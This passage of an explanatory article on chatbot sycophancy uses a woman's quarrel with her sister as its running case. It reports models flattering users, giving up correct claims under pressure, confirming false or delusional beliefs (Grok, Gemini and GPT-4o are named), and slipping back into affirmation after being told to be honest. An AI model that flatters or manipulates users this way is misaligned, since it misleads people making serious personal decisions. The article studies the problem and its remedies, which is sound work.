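| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Treated the user as the authority 26.1 points more often than the average model |
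| Grok 4.1 | Cited a named source 50 points more often than the average model |
| DeepSeek 7B | Dropped its claim in about 40% of replies |

Models were right to stand firm on questions of fact, because about 96 per cent of their first answers were correct, but advice can't be marked right or wrong in the same way. When users challenged advice, models referred them to an outside expert or source in 57 per cent of replies about health and 49 per cent about law, but only about 14 per cent about politics or religion, where there is no obvious professional to name. The study had no questions about family quarrels, but these probably resemble politics and religion in this respect. The best people to refer the woman to are her sister, who knows what she meant, and her father, who heard one end of the call.

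The scripted challenges contained no new evidence, so the study measures how models respond to pressure. A model that did well in the study might still hold to its claim too firmly when a user has information it lacks. The detailed results also depend on labels assigned by another model. In a sample of 320 replies, its label for what happened to the original claim matched a human expert's 71 per cent of the time. Agreement was better on the simpler question of whether the tested model had kept its claim in some form or given it up.

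### Comfort and challenge

The woman might like the sycophantic reply best. Braden Hall and William Hart (2026) had 438 people choose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it and one was a popular model with its default behaviour. Jason Lee reports on the blog Prism Agenda (2026) that people liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer answers and developed their thoughts further.

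The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. Hall and Hart conclude that people's preference for validation probably shapes chatbots at least as much as chatbots encourage lazy thinking.

It isn't clear that being challenged led to better thinking, though. People who are told they may be wrong have more to say in their own defence, so longer answers could mean they were arguing harder for what they already believed. People can also feel they have learned something when they haven't, and the experiment didn't follow anyone's decisions, which can be serious. Lee cites a South Korean government survey in which 449 of 1,019 recent users of generative AI had used it for mental health or counselling. About 80 of them said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on its advice.

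In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University argued that Cheng and colleagues left open what chatbots should be compared with. People flatter each other too, and highly rated comments from strangers may not reflect how people behave in real relationships. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes Meng's warning that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and less usable, which could discourage people from using it.

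In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026), Cheng and colleagues replied that the right comparison depends on the role a chatbot plays. People use the same system as an adviser, a source of neutral opinion, an editor and an assistant, and they expect different amounts of agreement in each role. The researchers chose judges with no stake in the conflict because people often see chatbots as neutral.

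This exchange suggests that a chatbot can mislead the woman if it takes her side to comfort her, as a friend might, and she mistakes its words for a mediator's impartial ruling. If it can't tell whether she wants an opinion or just someone to listen, it can ask. If she wants comfort, it can give her plenty without ruling on the phone call.

Developers find it hard to keep comfort separate from agreement. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five language models to write more warmly, in a study that appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026. According to the preprint, the warmer models' error rates on factual and medical questions were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the original models'. The warmer models were also more likely to confirm a user's false belief, especially if the user sounded sad. Training models to be cold did not have this effect, so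 the additional training alone doesn't explain it.

In the wording experiment by Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, a warm reply was no more influential than a machine-like one. The results are compatible because the experiment kept the verdict the same and changed only the style, whereas the warmer models also generated their own verdicts. A warm sentence at the start of a careful reply is therefore probably harmless, but training a whole model for warmth may also change its verdicts, especially for someone as exhausted as the woman. Developers who make a chatbot friendlier should check whether it also agrees more.

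### Ways to bring in the other side

Older research suggests that it matters how a chatbot asks people to consider another view. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with conflicting results. People tend to accept the study they like and find fault with the other. Asking participants to be as fair as possible did not prevent this, but asking whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had found the opposite did. So a chatbot that says "try to be objective about your sister" will probably achieve less than one that asks "what would you think if she had hung up on you?"

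Questions can work on real quarrels too. In a study published in 2013, Eli Finkel and colleagues followed 120 married couples for two years. Three times during the second year, half of the couples spent seven minutes writing about a recent disagreement from the perspective of a neutral third party who wanted the best for everyone. Their marital satisfaction stopped declining, while the other couples' continued to fall. A chatbot could easily ask the woman to try this. But Finkel's couples wrote their own answers, and if the chatbot supplied the neutral party's view itself, it would be giving a verdict again.

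Questions that a chatbot asks before answering can imply a judgment, as in "Why do you think you overreacted?", and a series of them is tiresome when the request is simple. One or two questions about facts that would change the answer are usually enough.

A chatbot can also present the strongest case for the other side. In the quarrel, this means saying what a reasonable sister might think. Arguing that every woman who hangs up is in the wrong would not help. People may discount the opposing case, because a chatbot that announces "I'll argue the other side now" may sound insincere. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared people who really disagreed with a group with people playing devil's advocate, and found that genuine dissent was better at making others think afresh.

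*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the chatbot's single authoritative voice with several personas shown together. The woman might read the views of a tired carer, a younger sister and a family mediator side by side, and would have to weigh them herself. This is an appealing way to reduce unearned authority, but the paper is a review and doesn't test the idea on users. The personas would also normally run on one model, which has only her account to work from. If all three took her side, she could easily count one opinion three times. The paper also cites evidence that a model's persona drifts noticeably within about eight turns.

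A chatbot can avoid much of this harm by telling people what would settle the matter, so they can check its view. This works best for questions of fact. For a moral disagreement, the chatbot can at least say which facts its judgement depends on and admit that the rest is a question of values.

### Do instructions to disagree work?

Most recent work on using instructions to reduce sycophancy concerns delusions, which a model clearly should not affirm. Lorenzo de la Rosa and Vijay Madisetti of the Georgia Institute of Technology simulated 1,280 conversations between eight models and users with delusional beliefs, based on 16 clinical scenarios. According to Lee, telling the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut replies that affirmed a delusion by 73.8 per cent. Having the model also check its answer before sending it raised the reduction to 77 per cent. If a model had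 affirmed the delusion in 40 replies out of 100, the instruction would reduce that to about ten, and adding the check would reduce it to about nine.

*Lost in Delusion* (2026) reports on 4,200 simulated conversations with six models, in matched versions with and without a delusion. The models detected distress equally well in both versions but differed in whether they acted on it. Having a model assess the conversation for signs of delusion, with explicit guidance on how to respond, made it less likely to confirm the delusion or help the user do something harmful. The paper suggests that each claim a model doesn't challenge makes the next one harder to challenge.

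Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, told models partway through a conversation to be honest, or had them assess their own behaviour. The models challenged the user's claims, then returned to affirming them within a few turns. When Luthra presented the same claims outside the conversation, the models criticised them correctly. Most of the tests used one small Claude model, so the result is tentative, but it fits the case of Allan Brooks, whose theory did not hold up when he described it to a chatbot that had not read the earlier conversation. Developers could have a fresh copy of the model review a claim without seeing the messages that led up to it.

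Newer models also do better without special instructions. 404 Media describes a test with a simulated delusional user named Lee, who believed that reality was a computer simulation. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, but the newer ChatGPT and Claude models held back in conversations of more than 100 turns. Futurism's *Hammer of Witches* (2026) reports that when Lee suspected something malevolent in the mirror, the older GPT-4o suggested calling a paranormal investigator.

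These results apply only partly to the sisters. A model can be confident that reality is not a simulation kept hidden by glasses-wearers and their medicines, but not that the woman was wrong to hang up. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses an instruction that tells the model to "Treat the user's claims as hypotheses to evaluate, not as instructions to agree" and to point out missing evidence. Both would help with the quarrel. But the instruction also tells the model to say clearly if the user is wrong, and a model that follows this too readily may blame the woman based on the same one-sided account that a sycophantic model would use to clear her.

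### Disagreement can carry unearned authority too

If people overrate a chatbot's impartiality, they will also give its criticism too much weight. Developers could make this worse by rewarding models for disagreeing. Suppose a chatbot objects regardless of the merits half the time, and the other half is right nine times in ten, like the chatbot in the earlier calculations. Suppose also that 1,000 people are each 80 per cent confident that they were right, and that 800 of them were. The chatbot would tell 440 of those 800 that they were wrong, along with 190 of the 200 who really were. About 70 per cent of the people it criticised would therefore have been right.

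If the woman is one of them, her confidence should fall from 80 to 70 per cent. If she mistakes the chatbot for an impartial judge, her confidence will fall to 31 per cent, and she may apologise for something that was her sister's fault. People who already blame themselves for everything, or whose partners have taught them to, are most at risk from this kind of error.

A chatbot can reduce the harm by giving reasons that the user can check. Suppose a user hung up on her sister during an argument about a promise. The chatbot could suggest that her sister may not have thought she'd promised, which the user can ask her about, instead of just saying "You were wrong to hang up", which she would have to take on trust. Developers can also check whether a model tells both parties to a dispute that they were in the wrong. If it does, its criticism is no more informative than the flattery it replaced.
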